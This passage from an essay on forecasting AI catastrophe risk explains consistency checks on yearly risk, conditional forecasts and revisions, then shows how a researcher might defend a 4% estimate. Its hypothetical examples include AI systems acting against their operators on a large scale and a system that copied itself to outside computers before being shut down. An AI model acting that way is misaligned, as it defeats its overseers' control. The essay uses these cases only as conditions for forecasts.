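The yearly risk doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050. These figures are consistent, but a forecaster who gives them must believe that the danger peaks before mid-century, perhaps because people learn to control AI or because the worst has happened by then. The human experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the three later deadlines, which implies a nearly constant risk of 0.06–0.09% a year. An expert who gave those numbers and also expected AI to become far more powerful should be ready to explain why the yearly risk hardly changes. Both sets of figures are medians at separate deadlines, so perhaps no single forecaster holds exactly these views.

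An estimate can also be checked against the forecaster's conditional forecasts, which should average to it when weighted by the chance of each condition. In an example from the adversarial collaboration, a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. The forecaster's estimate would be 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 25%. If the average had been 15%, the forecaster would have had to change at least one of the numbers.

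Revisions have to balance in the same way, so nobody should be able to predict whether the estimate will rise or fall. If a researcher says 4% now and fully expects to say 8% next year, the estimate should already be 8%.

A deadline makes this check less simple than it sounds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10% and the yearly risk is constant. If the first five years pass quietly, the chance for the remaining five is 5.1%. The estimate has drifted steadily down, as everyone could have predicted for a world without a catastrophe. But there was also a 5.1% chance that the catastrophe would happen in the first half and the estimate would jump to 100%. Together, these average 10%:

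5.1% × 100% + 94.9% × 5.1% = 10%

An estimate with a fixed deadline should normally fall as time passes without the event, unless bad news or a rising yearly risk offsets the shorter time remaining. An estimate of "10% within the next ten years" can stay at 10% every year only because each year's statement has a new deadline.

One or two revisions in the same direction don't prove that a forecaster is updating too slowly. Geoffrey Hinton has twice shortened his estimate of how far away the danger is, and new evidence could justify both changes. A long run of such revisions is more suspicious. Forecasters who raise their estimates of AI progress every year, and are still too low the next year, should make bigger revisions now. A dated list of every estimate, with the reason for each change, would let outsiders look for such patterns.

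All these checks have the same weakness as de Finetti's betting argument. A person can pass all of them with an estimate of 1% or 40%, so the checks can expose careless forecasting but can't show that a careful forecaster is right.

### Answers to three challenges

Suppose the researcher who gave 4% by 2040 has published the definition of the event and the early-warning question. Sooner or later someone will say, "You made it up." An honest answer accepts part of the charge:

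> "It's my judgement, not a measurement. I think there's a 40% chance that by 2035 AI can do nearly any job done on a computer. If it can, I think there's a 20% chance that such systems act against their operators on a large scale. If they do, I think there's a 50% chance that nobody stops them before they cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives 4%. Which of those numbers would you change, and why?"

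The critic can now dispute a particular step. For example, someone who thinks operators would stop the systems nine times in ten gets 0.8% instead of 4%. The researcher should avoid citing a good record on elections or benchmarks as if it settled the matter, since forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear connection with their views on long-run risk. If the researcher chose 4% first and the three steps afterwards, they should say the number is a hunch.

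By 2034 the likely challenge is "It hasn't happened."

> "I gave it a 4% chance by 2040 and published a yearly breakdown that put only 1% before now. So I thought there was a 99% chance we'd get this far safely, and someone who gave it no chance also expected us to. You can't tell from these years which of us is right. But I also expected about three serious incidents by now in which AI systems acted against their operators, and there has been one. That counts against me, and I've lowered my estimate for the remaining years."

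The last two sentences matter most, because without them no quiet year could count against the researcher. They work only if the researcher has already written down the three incidents and what counts as serious. A researcher who gave 90% by 2034 can't use this answer and should admit that the forecast did very badly.

The remaining challenge is "You changed your number." Here the researcher needs a copy of the earlier promise:

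> "In 2026 I said 4%, and I said I'd go to 10% if a company had to shut down a system that had copied itself to outside computers. That happened in March, so I'm now at 10%. I would have gone down to 2% if it hadn't happened by the end of 2030."

Sometimes an estimate will change for a reason nobody foresaw. The researcher should then say how far that reason moved the estimate and whether the old figure was reasonable given what people knew at the time. If only the deadline, the definition or the assumed policy has changed, the researcher is answering a different question and should also give a current estimate for the old one.
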